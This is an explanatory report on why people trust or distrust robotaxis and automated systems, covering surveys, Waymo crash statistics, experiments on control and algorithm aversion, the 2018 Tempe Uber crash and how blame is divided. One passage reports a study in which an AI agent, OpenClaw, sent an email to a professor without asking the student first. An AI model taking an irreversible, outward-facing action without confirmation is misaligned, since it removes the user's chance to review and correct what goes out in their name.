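In Los Angeles, where people can choose between robotaxis and cars with human drivers, the gap in perceived safety between the two depends on the danger. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* describes a survey of 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026. Only 9% considered robotaxis safe from accidents and only 12% said the same of Uber and Lyft, a difference that was not statistically significant. More respondents considered robotaxis safe from harassment or crime (23%) than Uber and Lyft (17%). Women accounted for almost all of that difference. Among them, 21% considered robotaxis safe from harassment and 13% considered Uber and Lyft safe, while men rated the two about equally.

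A passenger may therefore prefer a driverless car because there is no stranger in it. When rating safety from accidents, residents were much more likely to call private vehicles safe (27%) than Uber and Lyft, although humans drive both. Residents seem to have cared more about whether the driver was a stranger than whether the driver was human.

### The effect of riding

Surveys agree that riders are far more comfortable with self-driving cars than non-riders are. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports on a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026, about 7% of whom had ridden in a self-driving car. An earlier survey by the market research company JD Power (2024) also compared riders with people who lived near robotaxis but had not used them.

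| Survey | Measure | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power | Confident when riding | 76% | 34% in robotaxi cities, 20% in the general population |

Self-selection could in principle explain this whole difference. Of every 1,000 adults in Bishop's figures, about 50 had ridden, and 20 of those were extremely or very comfortable. About 930 had not ridden, and around 47 of them were that comfortable. So roughly 30% of the comfortable group had ridden, compared with 3% of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, people in the comfortable group would have to be about nine times as likely as others to take a ride.

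That ratio is large but plausible. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, people aged 25–44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people aged 65 or over (12.8% against 1.1%), and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as people with some college education. If ridership differs this much by age and education, it might also differ this much by enthusiasm for the technology.

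Riders' accounts suggest that selection and experience both affect trust. In July 2023, JD Power surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had either ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. According to ITS Digest, 47% of the riders gained trust during a ride and 51% kept the high level of trust they already had. Selection can explain why about half trusted robotaxis before riding, but not why most of the others remembered gaining trust. However, people do not reliably remember their past attitudes. These riders were also early adopters, so sceptics might react differently to a ride.

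Interviewing the same people before and after their first ride would avoid relying on memory, but it would still leave out people who never choose to ride. A better experiment would offer free rides to a random half of a city's residents, then compare that half, including people who ignored the offer, with the rest. Because chance alone would decide who received the offer, a difference between the groups could be attributed to it.

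Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control if something goes wrong, and that riders and non-riders hardly differ on this. Robotaxi passengers cannot take the wheel, yet 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone. Evidently, many people would like to have control but can be comfortable without it.

### Living near robotaxis

Comparing places avoids part of the selection problem, because residents see the cars whether or not they want to ride in them. In the 2024 JD Power survey, non-riders in robotaxi cities were 14 percentage points more confident than the general population. This gap could understate the effect of seeing the cars, since the keenest residents had probably already ridden and so were not counted as non-riders. But companies choose where to launch, and they may prefer places where people already like new technology.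 Residents of those cities would then have been more confident before the cars arrived.

A robotaxi service can operate for years without most residents coming to trust its driving, as in Los Angeles, where Waymo opened to the public in 2023. By spring 2026, 5% of county residents had used a robotaxi in the past year, compared with 28% for services such as Uber. Residents were less likely to call robotaxis safe from accidents than any other form of transport in the survey. Most had only seen the cars from outside, if at all, and people who watch a robotaxi pass learn that it can get down a street but little about how it handles an emergency.

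National results over several years are even less encouraging. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports an index of comfort with fully automated vehicles and interest in buying them. The index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 again in 2026, when it was based on 2,898 vehicle owners. The share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58% between 2024 and 2026, but knowing what the technology is does not seem to have made people trust it more.

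The flat index is much weaker evidence about the effect of riding, because so few people have done it. An earlier YouGov poll found that 3% of Americans had ridden in a driverless car. Suppose the true figure has since risen to Batur and Pendyala's 7%, and that riding caused the entire 51-point difference in comfort between riders and non-riders. The share of all Americans who feel comfortable would rise by only 0.04 × 51, or about two points. Bad publicity could easily cancel that out, so national opinion could stay flat for years even if every ride won someone over.

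Trust also depends on what the car is carrying. In the 2026 JD Power survey, 54% of respondents had high trust in self-driving vehicles for jobs such as picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children. The car drives equally well in both cases, so the difference must come from the stakes or from the lack of an adult to look after the child.

### Why driverless trains are easier to accept

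According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*, most Londoners would be comfortable riding self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a staff member on board, but most are uncomfortable with self-driving cars. Londoners have had far longer to get used to automated trains. The Victoria line has used automatic driving since the 1960s, and the Docklands Light Railway normally runs without a driver.

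An older survey by the law firm Kennedys complicates the obvious explanation, familiarity. Only 31% of people in the UK were comfortable with autonomous trains, which surprised Kennedys given how long the country had used them. London Loves Business published the figures for six places. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| | Comfortable with driverless trains | Comfortable with driverless taxis | Advantage of trains |
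|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58% | 29% | 29 points |
| Hong Kong | 32% | 15% | 17 points |
| Australia | 36% | 25% | 11 points |
| UK | 31% | 23% | 8 points |
| China | 59% | 55% | 4 points |
| US | 28% | 25% | 3 points |

A train is also easier to automate than a car because it doesn't steer or encounter cyclists, and signals keep it away from other trains. That is a good reason to trust software with a train sooner than with a car. Since trains are easier to automate in every country, their advantage should be similar everywhere if this were the only reason, but it ranges from 3 to 29 points.

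Familiarity fits the top of the table better. A great many people in Singapore and Hong Kong use the metro, and both cities have driverless lines. Most people in the UK live outside London and may never have ridden an automated train. Londoners may not realise they have, because Victoria line trains still have an operator in the cab. Even so, comparing six places that differ in wealth, politics and car ownership cannot establish the cause. Residents of Singapore and Hong Kong are also familiar with trains in general, not just driverless ones.

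Americans may give driverless trains little credit for being easier to automate than cars because they do not see trains as especially safe. In YouGov (2026), 75% of American adults called driving a car safe, and 57% said the same about riding on a train, subway or light rail. A quarter had no opinion about trains, and among those with an opinion, about 76% called each one safe.

The staff member could matter because he or she might be able to stop the train, would be someone to hold to account, and could lead passengers out of a tunnel. A staff member could also deal with other passengers, a concern unrelated to who drives the train. Only 6% of Los Angeles residents considered the Metro safe from harassment or crime. Batur and Pendyala similarly found that 25% of Americans would be comfortable alone in a self-driving car, but only 16% would be comfortable sharing one with strangers.

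If fear of strangers is the reason, passengers should be just as reassured by an attendant who cannot operate the controls as by one who can. If they want a human in control, they should prefer someone in a distant control room who can stop the train to that attendant. A survey could describe each arrangement to a different group of people and compare their answers.

### How often robotaxis crash

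Waymo's robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers, which makes the unease harder to justify. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

The crashes were hard to compare because companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers report far less. The researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the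 police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene.

This left 22% of 736 crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars accounted for 89, of which 64 happened with no human supervising. The cars had driven about 50 million miles in that mode, a rate of about 1.28 crashes per million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the human rate as 4.06, which would mean about 203 crashes over the same distance. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

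Waymo's cars were in injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often, which suggests that they don't avoid collisions only by braking so sharply that others hit them.

The researchers' judgements about which crashes to count could have biased the result. However, drivers don't report about half of all crashes, including many they should report, so the study's crash rate for human drivers is probably too low. If the researchers counted every robotaxi crash that a human driver should have reported, the study understates Waymo's advantage.

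Other limits are harder to address. Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so 50 million miles are too few to compare deaths. The results apply only to Waymo because other companies do not publish how far their cars drive, so a person who distrusts one of those companies' robotaxis has no comparable record to check.

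### Why people want machines to be much safer

Some people think being safer than human drivers is not enough. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from GHSA, an association of American road safety officials, criticizes people for expecting autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Both positions could be right. A city might reasonably demand fewer crashes from everyone, but that would not justify choosing the more dangerous driver in the meantime.

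Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, offer a psychological explanation. Many drivers think they are better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver may still seem more dangerous than they are. The safety they demand then depends on how good they think they are and how much improvement they want:

highest acceptable crash rate = average human rate × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *m*)

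Here *s* is how much safer than average the driver believes they are, and *m* is how much the car must improve on that believed level of safety. Human drivers average 4.06 crashes per million miles. Suppose a driver would switch to a car that halved their risk (*m* = 0.5). If they believe they are average (*s* = 0), the car's rate must be 2.03 or below, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 is well within that limit. If they believe they have half as many crashes as average (*s* = 0.5), the limit falls to about 1.02 and Waymo's rate is too high. The car would have to crash 75% less than the average human to meet this limit, and Waymo's cars crash 68% less.

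Such drivers may be right, because a few drunk, tired or reckless people can raise the average crash rate above that of most drivers. If ten drivers cover equal distances, and nine have 3 crashes per million miles while the tenth has 13.6, the average is 4.06 and nine of the ten are safer than average. For those nine, a car with Waymo's record would still reduce crashes by 57%, compared with 68% for a driver with the average rate. A driver would need a rate below 1.28 to be safer than the car. Some careful drivers may achieve this, but most probably don't.

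*Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 British drivers in which 73% said they would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems. The Los Angeles ratings are also consistent with people trusting their own driving, since residents were more likely to call private vehicles safe than cars with a hired driver.

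Overconfidence may help explain why people do not want to give up driving, but something else must explain why they prefer a human taxi driver to a robotaxi. Passengers would not be driving in either case, yet 85% of Britons would choose the human driver. Few people can think they are better than average at directing aircraft, yet the British respondents whom Mei and colleagues surveyed demanded at least as large a margin of safety from AI in air traffic control as in driving. Shariff and colleagues also point to algorithm aversion, which could affect passengers as well as drivers, but that label describes the preference more than it explains it.

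### Whether the car seems to have integrity

Crash rates measure how well a car drives, but people may also care whether it seems honest and well-intentioned. Many psychologists would say that only a person or an organisation can have these qualities. In four studies with a total of 3,937 participants in the United States, researchers tested whether people see integrity in autonomous vehicles. Their definition of integrity included that the car would "do the right thing" and communicate openly with passengers about potential dangers.

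The first study, of 455 people in spring 2019, examined whether trust in the technology helped predict support for autonomous vehicles after accounting for people's feelings about the vehicles and the risks and benefits they perceived. Two surveys, of 1,691 and 853 people, then distinguished competence from integrity, and the technology from its manufacturer. People who saw more integrity in the technology were more willing to use it.

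That correlation could mean that people who like the cars think well of them in every way. The fourth study addressed this possibility by randomly assigning 938 people to read messages that portrayed either the technology or its manufacturer as high or low in integrity and high or low in competence. Messages that raised the perceived integrity of the technology made people more willing to use autonomous vehicles and more supportive of policies that favoured them.

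The idea could explain why a good crash record has not persuaded more people, since the record is evidence only of competence. It also fits Mei and colleagues' survey, in which people rated AI as less honest than human drivers. But integrity and competence are hard to separate. The researchers count keeping people safe in unexpected circumstances as part of integrity, though a passenger could equally call it competence. The experiment also measured what people intended to do after reading a message, not whether they got into a car.

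If integrity does matter, companies could earn trust by being open about their failures as well as by reducing them. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who commented on the 2026 JD Power survey, argues that better engineering, larger trials and public education will not be enough without transparent performance data and clear accountability. Waymo already publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Researchers could test whether passengers notice this openness by comparing how much riders who have used both Waymo and its more secretive competitors trust each company.

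## Adjustable forecasts and automated chauffeurs: does control explain trust?

Unlike surveys about self-driving cars, experiments can show whether control makes people trust a machine more, because they give control to some people and withhold it from others. In these experiments, even slight control makes people much more willing to rely on an algorithm. But it also makes them more willing to rely on another person, and passengers tend to trust a human driver more than an automated one even when they control neither.

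### Adjusting an algorithm's forecasts

In the experiments where people abandoned a forecasting model after seeing it err, they could not change its forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, relaxed this restriction. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to estimate the student's percentile on a standardised maths test, meaning the percentage of test-takers who scored lower. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants learned that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned $5 if the forecasts used to set their pay were off by no more than 5 percentiles on average, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error.

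The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Before forecasting, three groups chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count. If they chose the model, one group had to accept its forecasts unchanged, another could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. The fourth group made no such choice, but saw every forecast from the model and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

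Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% and 73% in the two groups that could make limited adjustments. A second study, with 816 people online and a bonus of up to 50 cents, varied how much participants could adjust the forecasts. The table also includes a follow-up experiment with about 2,000 people, in which the alternative to using their own forecasts was to use either the model's or an earlier participant's.

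| Experiment | Source of the forecasts | Chose it with no adjustment | Chose it with limited adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Model | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any change to half the forecasts) |
| Study 2 | Model | 47% | 71% (up to 10), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |
| Follow-up | Model | 46% | 69% (up to 5) |
| Follow-up | Another person | 21% | 41% (up to 5) |

The size of the permitted adjustment made almost no difference in the second study. People also adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed. Those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by 5.0 on average, and those who could move it by 2 moved it by 1.3.

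These studies varied how much control participants had over the result and measured reliance, with money at stake. The percentages somewhat overstate the gain in reliance, because choosing an adjustable model commits a person to less than choosing a fixed one. In the second study, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 or 5 percentiles ended up significantly closer to those forecasts than people who could not adjust them at all, but people who could adjust by up to 10 did not. All three groups that could adjust were more accurate than the group that could not.

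A third study tested whether people would keep using the model after learning how far off it had been. In a first round of ten forecasts, 818 people used the model in the way the researchers assigned them. They then learned their average error and chose a method for a second round. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some form. Among people who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use them unchanged in the first round. Those who had been able to adjust the model also had more confidence in it relative to their confidence in themselves.

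Control may therefore improve people's opinion of an algorithm as well as their willingness to use it. However, people in the forced group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how badly they would have done. That could also explain why fewer of them chose the model.

### The same effect with human forecasts

In the follow-up experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues told participants that the model and the other person were equally inaccurate. Being able to adjust the forecasts did not matter more when they came from the model. It increased the share choosing the model by 23 percentage points and the share choosing the person by 20. The model's lead over the person was 25 points without adjustment and 28 with it. If losing control turns people against machines in particular, adjustability should have made a bigger difference for the model.

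People seem to dislike committing to use forecasts unchanged, whether they come from a person or a model. This can help explain why people prefer their own judgment to a machine's, but not why they would prefer a stranger's judgment to a machine's. However, the other person in this experiment was not an expert, and participants already leaned towards the model. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison where people start out trusting the human more, as they do with air traffic controllers.

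### Replications

The basic effect has held up fairly well. When 157 German students forecast share prices, 44% chose to use a forecasting computer if they had to accept its results, and 69% did if they could adjust the results by up to €5. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, and they again relied on the model significantly more when they could adjust it.

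Bohlen and colleagues also showed about half the participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information. These participants were only slightly more willing to choose the model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Being able to change the model's answer seems to have mattered more than knowing how the model reached it. But only 180 participants were given the choice, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the graphs.

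Participants in the bicycle study could move a forecast by 50 bicycles, more than 60% of the model's average error of 80, so the study did not test whether a tiny adjustment is enough. In the maths experiment, the two-percentile adjustment was only 11% of the average error.

In another replication, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) recruited people from two online platforms and only partly confirmed the effect of controlling the outcome. They also reported problems with reproducibility. The effect is probably real, but its size may depend on who takes part and how the researchers set up the task.

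### Influence or the feeling of influence

Adjusting the model's forecasts by two percentiles could add almost nothing to a participant's bonus. Someone who moved every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would have reduced an average error of 17.5 to 15.5. The bonus changed only at multiples of five, so both errors earned the same 20 cents. A few participants might have earned a higher bonus, since the model's error varied with the students they judged. Even so, allowing the adjustment raised the share choosing the model from 47% to 68%.

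People may have wanted to feel in control more than they wanted influence over the result. Langer (1975) introduced the term "illusion of control" for an expectation of personal success that is higher than the odds justify. In one experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets that all had the same chance of winning. Some picked their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When someone later offered to buy the tickets, those who had picked their own wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96. Langer argued that when a game of chance has features of a game of skill, such as choice, people treat the outcome as something they can affect.

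The forecasters had real influence, so they were not under an illusion in quite this sense. Wanting to adjust a forecast can also be sensible. In the bicycle study, 68 people were more accurate than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Those 67 presumably corrected some of the model's mistakes, which they could not have done without seeing its predictions. But the value people put on very small adjustments does look like Langer's result.

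Research on other forms of control is harder to interpret. Cheng and Chouldechova found that people were less averse to a model when they could choose the algorithm that produced it. Few of them could have known which algorithm would forecast better, so the choice resembled picking a lottery ticket. Letting people change the model's inputs did not reduce their aversion, although it should also have made them feel involved.

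In a similar condition of the share-price experiment, students could decide how heavily the computer weighted market sentiment, and 58% of them chose the computer. That was not significantly different from either the 44% who chose it when they had no influence or the 69% who chose it when they could adjust the results. With about 52 students in each group, the experiment was too small to establish whether influence over the inputs makes people more likely to choose the computer.

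An experiment could separate actual influence from the feeling of influence by letting people adjust each forecast by only a tenth of a percentile. If they still chose the model much more often than people who couldn't adjust it, accuracy could hardly be the reason.

### When people feel in control

The sense of agency, the feeling of causing events through one's own actions, does not always match the control a person has. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, describe an experiment in which a computer helped people with a pointing task by ignoring their wrong commands. This gave them less control over the pointer, but they felt more in control than when the computer carried out every command. But in a flight simulator, people felt less in control as automation increased. One suggestion is that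 help strengthens the feeling as long as people can credit themselves with the improvement, and weakens it once the machine does nearly everything.

Vantrepotte and colleagues examined whether a more reliable assistant makes people feel more in control. They analysed data from 34 people who watched a moving cloud of dots and pressed a left or right arrow to avoid it. In half the trials, participants had to follow the computer's choice. The researchers varied how often the computer was right and whether it displayed its confidence. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when they feel they caused the sound, so the researchers took underestimates as a sign that participants felt in control.

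Participants underestimated the delay by 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and by 127 with the most reliable one, which suggests they felt more in control with the worse system. The pattern appeared only when the computer displayed its confidence. Yet participants rated the most reliable system more useful (67 against 45) and more satisfying. Vantrepotte and colleagues think people put more effort into the task when they could not rely on the computer.

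However, the measure is doubtful. When the computer did not display its confidence, people underestimated the delay more if they had to follow its choice (156 milliseconds) than if they chose freely (121 milliseconds). If larger underestimates indicate a stronger sense of control, people felt more in control when they had no choice. The estimates may reflect effort or attention instead.

People agreed more with the choices the computer imposed as it became more reliable, though the experiment did not measure trust or reliance. Both their agreement and their judgments of usefulness reflected how well the computer did the job, regardless of how their sense of control changed.

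### Risky and irreversible tasks

Control might matter more when a mistake has serious consequences. In *Trust and Algorithmic Decision Making*, an undergraduate research article, Nguyen (2023) had 120 American adults imagine using four automated systems. Two were risky (driving a car and piloting an aircraft) and two were not (checking spelling and recommending films). Participants could direct the system closely in some scenarios, had limited input in others, and had no input in the rest. A questionnaire measured their trust.

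Trust averaged 3.35 for the risky systems and 3.85 for the others. People trusted systems less when they could not influence them, but limited and extensive control produced similar levels of trust. This resembles the finding that small adjustments worked as well as larger ones. The comparison between limited and extensive control is a weak test, though, because people in the two conditions felt almost equally in control (3.87 and 4.16 out of 5), while people without any input scored 2.13.

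Familiarity could also explain the effect of risk. Most people have used a spelling checker for years but never an automatic pilot, so they may have trusted the safer systems because they knew them. Nguyen does not report whether control made a bigger difference for the risky systems, which was the main reason to vary control and risk together.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students delegate real tasks to OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, send email and run commands on a computer. All had used chatbots, but none had used OpenClaw or anything much like it. After each of five tasks, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

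| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

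Students trusted the agent least with the email, although checking the assignment had higher stakes. Pochampally and colleagues attribute this to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else. In the assignment task, the agent only identified which file to submit, so the student could still check it. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One acknowledged telling it to send the email but still thought there should have been a chance to review it first.

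Some of the lost trust may have a simpler cause, since the students also thought the agent did the email task worst. That is less able to explain their wish to approve the agent's actions, which was about two points higher for the email than for the other tasks, while trust was less than one point lower. People can evidently want a veto over a machine they trust moderately well. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in many ways besides reversibility, and the email went through a test account.

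The students always had the same limited control, so the study does not show that a confirmation step would have raised their trust. It measured trust and the wish for control, but not reliance, because the students had to use the agent for every task.

### Passengers who cannot steer either way

Passengers don't control the car, whether a human or an automated system is driving. A German research team compared passengers' trust in a human driver and in automation, first on a public road and then in a simulator.

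Eleven students sat in the back of a research car and travelled the same route twice, once with a human driving and once with the car driving itself. Trust averaged 4.61 with the human and 4.30 with the automation, a statistically significant difference. The students also sweated more, a rough sign of stress, when the automated car joined an expressway. But the automation drove more slowly, taking about 36 seconds longer over a journey of around four minutes, so the students may have been judging how it drove.

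The simulator removed that problem. Twenty-four students sat in the passenger seat for four motorway drives. Software controlled the car every time, but in two of the drives an experimenter held the wheel and pretended to drive. The researchers also varied the driving style. The car began to overtake 150 metres behind the vehicle in front in the defensive style and 80 metres behind it in the sporty style. The table gives average trust.

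| Apparent driver | Defensive style | Sporty style |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.69 | 4.18 |
| Automation | 4.75 | 4.05 |

Overall, the students trusted the supposed human driver significantly more. When asked afterwards how they would like to travel in future, 15 preferred a human driver, nine had no preference and none preferred the automation. None of them could steer or brake in any drive, so losing control themselves cannot fully explain the difference in trust. They might have felt that they could ask a human to slow down, but that gives much weaker control than driving.

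The students' driving habits also suggest that people don't distrust automation because they hate giving up control of the car. If they did, those who usually drive should have reacted differently from those who usually ride as passengers. The researchers found no such difference, although with 24 students they could easily have missed one.

The students' trust depended on driving style as well as on who was driving. With the defensive style, they trusted the human more than the automation by 0.94 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations. With the sporty style, the gap was only 0.13 points. Sporty driving lowered trust in the human by twice as much as it lowered trust in the automation. If people always judged a machine's failings more harshly, trust in the automation should have fallen more. Perhaps the students saw sporty driving as recklessness in a person but as a setting in a machine.

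Other comparisons from the passenger's point of view have given mixed results. Hartwich, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *In the Passenger Seat*, gave 50 people an automated and a human-driven ride in a simulator, with identical manoeuvres. People felt less safe and comfortable in the automated ride, and understood and enjoyed it less. The study measured trust beforehand to divide participants into two groups, so its results concern the experience of the ride rather than trust in the driver. In contrast, Kohn and colleagues (2018) found that people shown traffic videos containing driving errors considered human and automated drivers equally trustworthy. That fits the small gap for sporty driving. But most of the simulated accidents in Zhang and colleagues' research did produce a gap, so bad driving does not always remove it.

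Unfamiliarity could explain the passengers' preference, since all of them had presumably ridden with human drivers many times and the students on the road had never been in an autonomous car. An operator's control could also explain it. But the students trusted the automation less even though an engineer sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. This is weak evidence, because there were only 11 students and the automated ride was slower, but it suggests that someone who could take over reassures passengers less than someone who is already driving. Wynns's airline passengers likewise felt safer with active pilots.

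## Crashes under shared control: who is blamed, the driver or the car

A person who supervises a machine and can take over from it is a safeguard, but can also be blamed if that safeguard fails. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Her death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat.

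### What the car and its supervisor did in Tempe

The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg.

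| Seconds before impact | The software | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object) | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches back to "other" and plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
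| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. They had also built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe. Uber relied on the supervisor to step in, but the car gave her no warning when the delay began.

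The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

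While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where, according to the NTSB, she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez's lawyers, however, said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023).

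The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of supervisors as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of supervisors in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the supervisors, but managers rarely watched the recordings. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had affected her judgment, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, so its finding of probable cause does not mean that Vasquez deserved more blame than Uber.

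### Who answered for the deaths in Tempe and Florida

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Polk (2019), an Arizona county attorney, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She also recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, since the video of the collision probably did not show this accurately. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Meyer (2019).

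Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, because with only one employee in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when". Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her failings against Uber's.

A Florida jury had to divide the fault for a crash between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a system that helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

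In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla argued that he was entirely to blame, but in February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company's side, lists the appeal as pending.

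The jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible for the crash, and Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that this is one reason the punitive award has no legal basis. But a share of the fault does not measure how badly someone behaved. Two slightly careless parties could each be 50% at fault, and so could two extremely reckless ones. The jury could consistently think that McGee contributed more to the crash and that Tesla's conduct still deserved punishment.

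One verdict is weak evidence of how juries in general would divide the fault, especially as Tesla usually settles such cases before trial. In September 2026, it settled a case in which a Model S on Autopilot had hit a fire engine in California, killing the driver, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla may be settling the cases in which it expects a jury to assign it the most blame.

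### When the driver and the car both make mistakes

In experiments, a human and a machine can make exactly the same mistake, which rarely happens in real crashes. Awad et al. (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver and a secondary driver that monitored the primary driver and could override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

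In some crashes only the secondary driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed. In others both drivers made mistakes, the primary driver by heading towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver by failing to swerve away. Participants used scales from 0 to 100 to rate how much the human, and either the car or the company that designed it, was to blame and had caused the death. The researchers found similar results for both questions in the early studies and analysed them together.

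When only one driver made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver. In the first study, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating, while being human added only about 2, a difference the researchers did not consider reliable.

When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. The table shows how many more points the human received in each study.

| Study | Participants in the analysis | Extra blame for the human | Standard error |
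|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 389 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 375 | 10.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

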